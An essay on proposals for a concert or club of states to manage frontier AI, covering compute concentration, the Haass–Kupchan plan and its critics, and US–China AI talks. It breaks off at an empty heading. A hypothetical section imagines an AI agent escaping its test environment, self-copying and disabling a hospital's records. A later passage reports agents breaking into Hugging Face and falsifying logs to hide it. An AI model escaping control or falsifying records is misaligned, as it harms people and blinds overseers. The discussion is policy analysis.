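# A concert of powers or a club of states to manage frontier AI: the proposals and their critics

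## What concerts and clubs are, and why they are proposed for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build nearly all of it, mostly in two countries, but the dangers that worry governments (cyberattacks, new weapons, systems that escape their developers' control) cross borders. No international body has authority over it. Several authors and governments have therefore proposed that a small group of states should manage frontier AI without waiting for the rest of the world to agree. Some propose a concert, which would bring rivals together as the Concert of Europe did with the great powers of the nineteenth century. Others propose a club of like-minded states, which would share rules, chips or a joint AI project and withhold the benefits from states that do not accept its terms.

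### Five kinds of small group

A concert is an informal standing arrangement in which major powers, including rivals, consult one another and restrain themselves. In the pure form that Humphreys (2017) describes in *Concerts as a mode of ordering in world politics*, great powers that recognise each other's status try to make war among themselves rarer and less severe by accommodating some of their competing interests. They still compete over the rest. The members need not share values or an identity, and war between them remains possible. No single member dominates, since an arrangement in which one state set the rules for the others would be hegemony. Humphreys also expects concerts to stay within security matters. On that view, a concert for AI would deal with dangers that great powers pose to one another and leave consumer protection or copyright to other bodies.

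States may not be able to set up a concert whenever they see the need for one. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Humphreys quotes, held that concerts form only after a major war against a state bidding for dominance. If he was right, nobody can found a concert to prevent such a war. Humphreys drops this condition because it would rule out by definition what present-day advocates want to build. That is a fair reason for choosing a definition, but it does not show that Jervis was wrong about the history.

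An alliance, such as NATO, commits its members to help each other against an adversary, whereas a concert includes the potential adversary. A club gives its members a benefit that it can withhold from others, in return for keeping its rules. Members of the European Union's single market, for example, trade freely with each other because they accept common regulations, while outsiders face border controls. Economists call the withheld benefit a club good, and for AI the obvious candidate is access to advanced chips. Authors often use "club" more loosely. Humphreys applies the word to the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. The American foreign-policy scholars Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan, in Project Syndicate's *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, call the whole American alliance system a club of democracies. Their usage is reasonable, since a defence guarantee is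 also a benefit that members share and outsiders lack.

"Minilateral" describes only the size of a group, so concerts, clubs and alliances can all be minilateral. Miles Kahler, a political economist, coined "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím made it popular in 2009. In *Minilateralism*, Naím proposed inviting the fewest countries that could make the largest difference to a given problem. For climate change he put this "magic number" at about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. The Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate is such a group.

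A consortium involves more joint work than any of these, because several states fund, build and govern one project. Writers on AI most readily cite CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as an example.

### The Concert of Europe in outline

The Concert grew out of the settlement that ended the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia agreed in November 1815 to meet periodically, and in 1818 they admitted France, the power they had just defeated. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes 2017) lists 26 meetings that historians widely assign to it. Its members' central promise was not to redraw Europe's borders without consulting one another. They often threatened one another at these meetings but seldom acted on the threats, and they passed up gains within their reach. Russia repeatedly declined to exploit the weakness of the Ottoman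 Empire, and Britain accepted a neutral Netherlands that it could have turned into a satellite. The Concert had few binding procedures and no permanent staff, and beyond the founding treaties its members wrote down almost nothing about how they would decide. Some scholars credit this looseness for its success. The five powers fought no war among themselves from 1815 until the Crimean War began in 1853. Realist scholars, who explain peace by the distribution of power, doubt that the Concert deserves the credit. Lascurettes thinks that how leaders talked and behaved is evidence against their view, though a single case on one continent leaves room for doubt.

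### Why a small group looks attractive for AI

The argument begins with compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), an Oxford-led proposal, estimated that the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The US and Chinese figures match those of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, for large clusters of AI chips as of May 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) used customs and production records and reported that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The older estimate covers clusters in operation at one date, while the newer one follows chips to their destination over more than four years,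 so the lower figures do not show that either country's share has fallen.

China's share is the least certain of these figures. The Federal Reserve (2026), which draws on Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Even if the 15% figure excludes all of those chips, adding them would raise China's share to only a little over 20%, and the United States would still have several times as much compute.

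AI compute is more concentrated by owner than by location. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter. Not all of these owners are frontier developers, the companies or public bodies that train frontier AI. Epoch AI thinks leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic probably use less than half of all AI compute, though their share is growing.

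The cost of a single training run does more to limit the number of frontier developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) projects that a frontier run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Almost no company could pay for that, and no university or start-up could. The projection assumes that ever larger runs keep producing better systems; if they stop doing so, the number of frontier developers could grow again. Using Epoch's database of notable models, Dror Poleg found in August 2026 that the United States and China accounted for nearly all frontier training compute.

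This concentration helps a concert because few governments have to agree. On the blueprint's figures, two countries host 90% of the compute. It also lets the members of a club withhold something outsiders need. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026), so a handful of states along the supply chain could in principle decide who gets them.

The other half of the argument is speed. When Naím wrote, the last global trade deal dated from 1994, when 123 countries agreed to create the World Trade Organization, and the last large nuclear non-proliferation agreement from 1995. His list is now out of date, since nearly every state joined the Paris climate agreement of 2015. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise argues that binding conventions take painstaking negotiation and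 will be impossible on many AI questions in the short and medium term. Meanwhile, Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow about 36-fold during three years of treaty negotiations.

Small groups are not reliably quick, however. Haass and Kupchan complain of grandstanding and paralysis in the United Nations Security Council, but the paralysis they describe is among its five veto-holding members, a small group that includes rivals. Franklin Roosevelt used the Concert as a guide when he designed that group. Haass and Kupchan propose a consultative body without formal procedures, so they evidently object to the veto and the public setting, and a concert for AI would have to avoid both. A small club of friendly states avoids paralysis only by excluding the states most likely to disagree.

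Excluding countries also creates problems. Naím expected uninvited countries to call the method undemocratic, and he answered that any country willing to follow the rules should be able to join later. But joining later does not give a country a say in what the rules are. Aspenia Online's *The elusive Concert of Powers* recalls that middle-sized countries such as Canada and Australia were among the loudest opponents of Roosevelt's plan, and expects states such as Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey to resent their place in a new hierarchy. The Carnegie Endowment warns that where many partial bodies overlap, dissatisfied states choose the forum that suits them or found competing ones.

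### Two questions that sort the proposals

The designs for AI differ most in whether the group includes rivals, and in whether members build AI together or coordinate rules for AI that companies and states keep building separately. Each of the four combinations has at least one published proposal.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that includes rivals and coordinates their rules. Led by the United States and China, it would cap the scale of AI training, ban research that leads towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), and check compliance by tracking chips. The plan relies on verification because the parties do not trust one another, which makes it considerably stricter than a historical concert. Haass and Kupchan's steering group of six powers, a design for world order in general,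 is a looser arrangement of the same type.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also propose coordinating rules, but they would exclude rival states. They want democracies to speed up approval of each other's data-centre investments, secure critical minerals together, and adopt common standards for transparency and for reporting AI incidents. Each country would still host its own data centres, and companies would still train their own models. Their stated aim is to keep the democratic world at the centre of AI, ahead of China.

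In the boldest design, rivals build AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The United States and China could champion it, every other state could join, and members would share the benefits. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to the necessary ban on developing advanced AI elsewhere.

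Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", pool chips and researchers and train competitive models of their own. The group's rivals, including the United States, would remain outside.

The blueprint's own figures give a rough idea of how much compute stands behind each design.

| Proposal | Rivals | Members would | Share of world AI compute in the core states |
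|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Inside | Coordinate rules | About 90% (United States and China) |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Outside | Coordinate rules | About 80% (United States and European Union), plus other democracies |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Inside | Build together | About 90%, if the United States and China both join |
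| Abecassis and colleagues | Outside | Build together | At most 10% |

A group that included both superpowers could restrain almost all frontier training, if its members trusted each other or could verify compliance. The coalition of democracies has nearly as much compute and would find it easier to negotiate, but its agreements would not restrain China's developers. The bridge powers cannot restrain anyone at the frontier, but they can hope for a supplier that neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off. What each group could achieve depends heavily on whether the United States is a member. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also considers a partnership of allied states and companies under American leadership. Like the bridge powers, it would build AI without its rivals, but it would have most of the world's compute.

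These categories overlap. The MAGIC laboratory would need a worldwide rule against large training runs elsewhere, so its members would regulate AI as well as build it. The coalition of democracies would do some safety research jointly.

Critics raise three main objections to such designs. First, they call the designs cartels, groups of suppliers that limit output or entry for their own gain, because a rule on who may buy chips or train large models also protects the firms and states already in the lead. Second, they suspect that a club disguises one state's dominance. A critic quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, faults the United States for demanding export discipline from its partners in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, while allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Third, they doubt that states without shared values can manage anything so consequential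 together, since even the Concert's members fell out from 1820 onwards over whether to suppress liberal revolutions.

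## How a new concert of powers would work

Haass and Kupchan (2021) set out a detailed plan for a global concert in *The New Concert of Powers*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2021. They offered it as a remedy for world disorder in general, and AI appears only once, in a list of technologies that need common rules, alongside 5G networks and virtual currencies. The plan is still useful for thinking about frontier AI because its procedure is specific enough to test on an imagined emergency.

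### The 2021 design

The six members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together account for roughly 70% of the world's economic output and of its military spending. Haass and Kupchan chose them for power and influence alone. They include the EU as a bloc because its member states have more weight together than separately. At the time, Germany's economy was worth about $4 trillion and the EU's about $19 trillion. Russia's economy was smaller than Brazil's or Canada's, but they include Russia because of its nuclear arsenal and its reach into the Middle East and Africa.

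A concert chosen for its members' role in frontier AI would have a different membership. According to figures from Abecassis and colleagues, the United States, China and the EU hold about 95% of the world's compute, which leaves 5% for India, Japan, Russia and every country outside the concert. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, would not be a member. Haass and Kupchan considered a group of only the United States and China but rejected it. They argued that much of the world would lie beyond the pair's reach, that the two would need other states' support, and that they might end up dividing the globe into spheres of influence. The first reason is weaker for AI because the two countries host most of the compute.

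Each member would send a permanent representative, ranking at least as high as a UN ambassador, to a headquarters outside the members' territory. Haass and Kupchan suggest Geneva or Singapore. A small secretariat would support the representatives, the chair would rotate among members every year, and leaders would meet on a fixed schedule and at short notice in a crisis. Four regional organisations, one each for Africa, the Arab world, South-East Asia and the Americas, would keep delegations at the headquarters. They could help shape the agenda but would join the members' meetings only when their regions were under discussion. Britain belongs to none of the four and has left the EU, so it could take part only by invitation.

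The members would take no votes, hold no vetoes and sign no binding agreements. They would talk in private until they reached a consensus, and a member that disliked the result would stand aside without blocking it. Haass and Kupchan take this practice from the original Concert. Britain opposed suppressing the liberal revolts in Naples and Spain in the 1820s but let other members go ahead, and France did the same when the others intervened in Egypt in 1839 and 1840. After exploring the alternatives, a member could still act alone where it saw a vital interest. The rest would then coordinate their response. Other bodies would carry out whatever the concert agreed: the United Nations for peacekeeping, the International Monetary Fund for emergency credit, and the World Health Organization for public health.

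The concert's only severe penalty is to expel an aggressor that routinely threatens other members. Haass and Kupchan assumed that no member was bent on conquest. They called Russia's seizures of land in Georgia and Ukraine worrying, but judged that neither Russia nor China had yet become an "implacably aggressive state". Eleven months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The other members would have had a strong case for expelling Russia, and an AI concert would have lost little by it. But the threat of expulsion is weakest against the United States and China, the two members whose conduct matters most, because an AI concert without either of them would have little left to manage.

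### The Frankfurt proposal and Kupchan's network

Kupchan had worked on the idea before. In October 2014, more than 20 researchers from China, France, Germany, India, Russia, Britain and the United States met in Locarno, Switzerland, to finish the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's policy paper *A Twenty-First Century Concert of Powers*. Kupchan, Humphreys and Lascurettes were among its co-authors, so the 2014 and 2021 designs are not independent of each other.

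The Frankfurt version is narrower in subject and more cautious about membership. *Ein Mächtekonzert für das 21. Jahrhundert* (Müller, Jüngling and colleagues, 2014), an earlier report from the same project, is presented as a blueprint for a multilateral security institution sustained by the great powers. The later policy paper sets out criteria for membership before discussing candidates. According to its Russian edition, *«Концерт великих держав» XXI века* (Albaret, Badie and colleagues, 2014), the first criterion is influence in world affairs, which comprises a state's potential, sense of purpose, results and recognition by others. The second is legitimacy, which requires a balanced membership. A chapter of the paper also covers the historical Concert's failings and how a new one could fail.

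These criteria suit AI better than a fixed list of six, because a state's influence over frontier AI can differ greatly from its overall influence. But the criteria also conflict. Choosing members by their influence over AI would shrink the concert to two or three, while balancing the membership would bring in states from Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia that train no frontier systems. Haass and Kupchan openly resolve the same conflict in favour of effectiveness and accept that their format reinforces hierarchy.

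In *Bringing Order to Anarchy*, Kupchan (2026) replaces the single steering group with several. He expects power to spread from the West to Asia and from the North to the South, and authority to pass to the regions as it does. In a Georgetown School of Foreign Service interview, *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, he says that each region will "play by its own rules and norms". He would place a system of concerts above the regions, made up of informal groups of key states that oversee matters no region can handle alone. The Council on Foreign Relations, where Kupchan is a senior fellow, describes them as steering groups that include both democracies and autocracies. Part of the scheme has a precedent in the Frankfurt project, whose later Routledge book includes a chapter on regional organisations by Alexander Nikitin and Oleg Demidov, "Concert of Concerts".

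One clear advantage of a network is that states could set up a concert for frontier AI with its own members, without having to settle Russia's claim to a seat on European security. The regional half of the scheme suits AI less well. Kupchan starts from the spread of economic power. In his 2026 essay *Between Two Orders*, he projects that the Western democracies' share of world output will fall from almost 70% after the Cold War to less than 40% by 2060, and that China, India and Indonesia will probably be among the four largest economies later in the century. Compute has not spread in the same way, and most regions have no frontier developer to regulate. Software that escapes from a data centre in Virginia can also reach Jakarta within seconds. Kupchan lists managing technological advance among the reasons to cooperate across ideological lines, but he told his Georgetown interviewer that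 he, like many professors of diplomacy, has "scant exposure to AI".

### An escaped agent, step by step

Suppose a company in the United States is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. The agent escapes its test environment and copies itself to rented servers in several countries. One copy breaks into a large Indian hospital's network and disables the patient records. Surgeons cancel operations, and some patients die. India and the United States would both belong to the concert proposed in 2021, but they have no mutual defence treaty.

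In the first hours, nobody in India knows whether the attacker is a criminal gang, a hostile government or a stray piece of software. The concert cannot find out either, because it has no investigators or monitoring equipment of its own. But its Indian and American diplomats see each other every day. If the United States knows what happened and tells India, India has no reason to retaliate against Pakistan or China for something neither did. Making this exchange possible may be the most valuable thing a concert could do in the crisis, and it requires no vote or treaty.

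This requires Washington to know about the escape and be willing to disclose it. Haass and Kupchan believe that a concert could have helped to contain Covid-19, because critical information left China too slowly and the leaders of the G7 held no video call about the disease until the middle of March 2020. A standing body would have met sooner. But the delay in sharing information arose inside China, and a concert without binding duties cannot make a member report bad news. AI adds another possible delay, because the company has to tell its own government first. If the agent had escaped from a secret military laboratory instead, the United States would have had a strong reason to say nothing.

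On the second day, India asks for an emergency session. The United States may object that a company's accident is a domestic matter, and the plan does give members wide latitude at home. But national policies with harmful effects abroad "become the concert's business", so India can raise American rules on laboratory security. The Americans can answer that the company broke those rules and that no policy was at fault. No court or founding text would settle the argument, and the plan does not make the United States step aside if it holds the chair that year. The members could invite the company to explain itself, as Haass and Kupchan would invite Google to a discussion of digital governance, but they could not compel it to attend.

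The urgent task is to find the remaining copies of the agent. The United States could share the technical traces that identify it, and every member could then order its cloud providers to find and delete any copies. If all six members agreed, the search would cover at least 95% of the world's compute. For servers elsewhere, the members would ask the regional organisations and individual governments, including Britain's, to help.

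The right to stand aside becomes a weakness when the task is to search for a program that copies itself, because one large country that declines to search gives the program a place from which to spread again. Russia could not veto the search, but it might spoil it by staying out. The original Concert's habit of letting objectors sit out suits tasks that some members can finish alone. Austria, for example, could put down the revolt in Naples without British help, so Britain's abstention mattered little to the others. In a search, the members would need everyone with substantial compute, and under the concert they could only persuade them to take part.

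The concert would next hand the emergency over to another body, but Haass and Kupchan don't name one for AI. The World Health Organization could help the hospital's patients, but it does not track down software. That work would fall to national cybersecurity agencies, coordinated through whatever arrangements they already had. To delegate AI emergencies, a concert would first have to persuade its members to create or equip an agency to handle them.

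Weeks later, India wants compensation and a promise that American laboratories will contain their agents better. The concert cannot order either, but it can broker a voluntary payment and draft a norm, for example that members warn one another within a day of learning that an agent has escaped. If the United States later ignored the norm, the other members could agree on a response, such as closing their markets to the company's products. They probably would not do this to the state with most of the world's compute.

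### The critics and the authors' replies

*Foreign Affairs* followed the essay with two critical responses and a reply from Haass and Kupchan, and Al Majalla reprinted the exchange. Nicu Popescu of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote the more hostile response, first disputes how long the Concert kept the peace. In Project Syndicate, Haass and Kupchan had credited it with half a century of peace. Popescu counts 38 years, from 1815 to the Crimean War, and points out that the Cold War kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly for 43. He adds that the much-criticised order after the Cold War was already in its 32nd year and would match the Concert if China, Russia and the United States avoided war with one another for six more. Five of those six years have now passed without such a war, despite the fighting in Ukraine.

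Haass and Kupchan accept the figure of 38 years and reply that they would gladly take a similar run, until 2060. Their answer is good enough for AI, because governments want to get through a period in which the technology changes greatly each year, and an arrangement that worked for even ten years would be worth having. Popescu's objection that the Concert failed to anticipate Prussia's military build-up is stronger, because a state or company could gain a lead in AI much faster than Prussia built an army.

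Popescu argues that diplomacy restrained Russia's advances against the Ottoman Empire because Russia knew that other members of the Concert of Europe might combine to fight it. He expects nuclear deterrence to make such threats much less credible in the proposed concert, which would remove the urgency that once pushed members to settle. Haass and Kupchan's reply does not address this point, although it is the most serious objection to a general concert if he is right.

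The pressures that led the powers to settle in the 1820s carry over to AI only in part. No government will go to war with a nuclear power over how a company tests its agents, so an AI concert could not rest on the fear of war. States can still put pressure on one another's AI industries by refusing to sell chips, closing their markets or shutting a foreign company out of their data centres. Those threats are credible even against a nuclear power. But the United States holds far more of this leverage than any other member, so it could press the other five much harder than they could press it, whereas in the 1820s several powers could check one another. Fear of an AI disaster might also give the members a reason to settle, though less reliably than fear of war did, since each government may believe that the disaster will strike somewhere else.

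Popescu also expects a concert to conflict with the Western alliances. He doubts that China would have joined the United States and the EU in sanctioning Russia over Ukraine if a concert had existed in 2014. He also cannot imagine the Americans and Europeans siding with Russia out of great-power solidarity after Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian aircraft in 2015. He predicts that either the alliances or the concert would soon collapse. Haass and Kupchan call this a false choice. They say the alliances would remain central, and the four democratic members would use the concert to contain their differences with China and Russia without giving way to aggression.

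That reply works for the imagined hospital, because an accident does not force anyone to choose between an ally and a rival. It works less well for the supply of chips. Through Pax Silica the United States asks its partners to restrain their exports, while in a concert it would discuss joint restraint in AI development with China. China would have good reason to ask for easier access to chips in return. Each American concession would weaken Washington's case to its partners for restraining exports. A concert that kept to accidents and warnings could avoid this conflict for a while, but one that tried to limit frontier training would face it immediately.

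Taiwan raises a related problem. Haass and Kupchan want members to rule out changing borders by force unless there is an international consensus. Aspenia Online doubts that China would accept this for Taiwan, which Beijing treats as an internal matter. It argues that recognising spheres of influence would be more coherent, but that world opinion would reject it. Haass and Kupchan reject it too. A war over Taiwan would also cut off the main supply of AI chips, so an AI concert would depend on a promise that China is unlikely to make.

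The plan also met opposition inside the Council on Foreign Relations, where Haass was then president. In *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone*, first published in World Politics Review, Patrick criticizes the proposal by Haass and Kupchan, whom he introduces as his boss and his colleague. He thinks their nostalgia for the nineteenth century is misplaced and warns that the mechanism could create more problems than it solves. He also notes their concession that the members would share fewer norms than defenders of the liberal order want, because democracies and autocracies would have to agree to disagree about human rights. The charge of anachronism has some force for AI. The powers of 1815 commanded the armies they promised to hold back, whereas an American representative in Geneva could promise restraint only on behalf of private companies and would need domestic law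 to make the promise good. Haass and Kupchan answer critics of their focus on states by arguing that states remain the most capable actors and can invite companies when they need them, but this does not solve the problem.

Alan Alexandroff and Colin Bradford also want a concert, but they think six members are too few. In the exchange that Al Majalla reprinted, they argue that India and Japan would have to mediate among China, Russia, the United States and Europe, which is too much to ask of them. They would instead use the G20, the forum of large economies, where shifting coalitions give governments more room to manoeuvre. It already runs working groups and ministerial meetings all year, 11 of them in the months before the 2021 summit. To act as a concert, it would need a small permanent secretariat and a mandate to discuss security. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the G20's response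 to the financial crisis of 2008–2009 seemed to confirm that the revived group was a robust means of collective action.

Haass and Kupchan see no logic in the claim that 20 states would bargain better than six. They observe that governments chose small groups for the hardest problems, such as the six-party talks on North Korea, the P5+1 negotiations with Iran and the Normandy group on Ukraine. These examples show that diplomats prefer small groups, but they are poor evidence that small groups succeed. North Korea kept its weapons, the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, and the Normandy group did not prevent Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

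Moving to the G20 would give Britain and South Korea seats, though not Taiwan. It would also add Brazil, Indonesia and other states whose help might be needed to find an escaped AI agent. But none of the new members has enough compute to make Washington or Beijing compromise on frontier training. The larger forum therefore looks more useful for spreading warnings and organising a response than for limiting what the two leading AI powers build.

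## Whether rivals without shared values can manage AI together

Many critics think the United States and China cannot manage frontier AI together because they disagree too deeply about how people should be governed. They argue that powers restrain themselves only when they trust one another, that powers trust one another only when they share an idea of legitimate order, and that today's powers share no such idea. If all three claims are true, no choice of members or procedure can make a concert for AI work.

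In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Reorders*, Chaesung Chun and Inhwan Oh of the East Asia Institute in Seoul write that past spheres of influence were stable only when the strongest states agreed, openly or tacitly, on the limits of their authority. They think the United States, China and Russia are unlikely to agree on this now, because they deeply distrust one another, their ideologies are far apart, and technological rivalry has turned even trade into a security problem. Of these reasons, only ideology is directly about values.

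### Kissinger's two accounts of legitimacy

The premise about legitimate order draws most on Henry Kissinger, who studied the Concert of Europe as a historian before he became American secretary of state. In *A World Restored* (1957) he defined legitimacy as "no more than an international agreement about the nature of workable arrangements" and about the permissible aims and methods of foreign policy, and he warned against confusing it with justice. An order is legitimate in this sense, however its members govern themselves, if no great power is dissatisfied enough to try to overturn it, as Germany was after the Treaty of Versailles.

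Kissinger's later account, in *Diplomacy* (1994), was more demanding. He argued that shared values, as well as a balance of power, had held the Concert's continental members together. The balance limited their opportunities to use force, and a common sense of justice made them less inclined to use it. Critics of a concert with China usually have something like this account in mind. It fits Austria, Prussia and Russia, whose monarchs all feared revolution, better than it fits Britain.

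Haass and Kupchan draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Britain and France were becoming more liberal while the other three powers remained absolute monarchies, yet all five kept meeting. Haass and Kupchan would therefore give a new concert's members wide latitude in domestic affairs. Kupchan's earlier research gives this reasoning limited support. In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), he listed compatible social orders and cultural commonality among the conditions for lasting peace between former rivals, and the Concert was one of his cases. But he was explaining how war becomes unthinkable, and a concert for AI could be useful long before its members reach that point.

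AI makes domestic and international matters harder to separate. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so developers train the state's ideology into the product. China and the United States are unlikely ever to agree on how a model should answer questions about Tiananmen Square, but they could still settle on a way to test whether it helps someone make nerve gas.

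Kissinger's looser definition of 1957 points to a different difficulty, which is that Washington regards withholding chips as a permissible method of foreign policy and Beijing does not. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The dispute over chips is about the rules of competition and would probably continue even if the two countries had the same constitution.

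### Sharing a fear without sharing values

Governments that share little else can still fear the same event. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Two years later they signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and because neither side trusted the other, it allowed each to send inspectors to the other's territory. Rivals can therefore agree to restraint without fully trusting each other, since inspection can partly replace trust.

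The political scientist Arthur Stein explained in *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) when a shared fear is enough for states to cooperate. In what he called a dilemma of common aversions, states want to avoid the same outcome and only have to agree on how, like drivers choosing a side of the road. Once they have agreed, nobody gains by cheating. In a dilemma of common interests, each side does better if it cheats while the other keeps the bargain, so the parties have to monitor one another.

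Frontier AI presents both dilemmas. An agreed way to tell an accident from an attack serves both Washington and Beijing, whatever they think of each other's politics. But if they agreed to limit training, either could gain a capability lead by secretly training a larger model, so each would want a way to verify the limit before accepting it.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that most major powers now fear the same AI risks. Governments from Washington to Abu Dhabi list the same four dangers: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. Some also use a similar threshold to identify the models that worry them, roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training.

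The evidence for this convergence is uneven. The American bill that GCSP cites was a discussion draft, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 planned only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Similar rules for domestic companies also create no commitments between governments. Beijing and Washington may mean different things by "manipulation" because their values differ, and Beijing could apply the word to what Washington would call news. They are much less likely to disagree about the dangers of engineered pathogens or runaway software.

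### Bletchley and Lima

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to identify risks together and to develop their own policies, recognising that national approaches may differ. This was close to what Haass and Kupchan recommend, and it was easy to sign because it required no specific action. When the summit turned to practical measures the next day, the group divided along familiar political lines, and a smaller set of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing models before release.

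A year later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower statement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes this promise as the forerunner of what Trump and Xi discussed in 2026. The promise was specific and covered one of the most dangerous uses of AI. But no nuclear power is known to want a machine to make that decision, so neither president gave up anything he wanted, and they provided no way to verify compliance. Broader talks went less well. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks in general, but they held no second round before Biden left office.

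### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

Trade negotiators resumed official talks on AI. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held an AI dialogue during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi was in Washington on a state visit at the time, and by the end of the visit he and Trump had agreed to continue the talks.

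The two governments published separate accounts. China's foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, announced "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), had much the same contents but replaced AI with "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the new name. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published later the same day, referred only to AI. The name has no practical effect, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about agreements that one government announces on behalf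 of both.

Neither government explained in September what would count as an incident. Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents in research. The threshold would determine how often the governments use the channel. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. That would arguably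 have required a message to Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.

It is also unclear who would staff the channel. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who both work mainly on the economy, led the September dialogue, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN. Triolo expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. He adds that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents. GCSP notes that California already requires such reports, that New York's law sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and that Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting. In July the US Congress was still debating a national rule.

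Even over a well-staffed channel, a government that calls to say its laboratory lost control of an agent must hand over evidence to be believed, because a government that had launched the attack on purpose would say the same. That evidence, such as records of what the agent did, may reveal how the caller's best systems work. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect such information. The records may also be unreliable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

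Progress after September was slow. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he had not said whether the incident channel was working. UDN reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), urged the two governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Whether the officials met on the 27th is unconfirmed.

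### The Shenzhen summit

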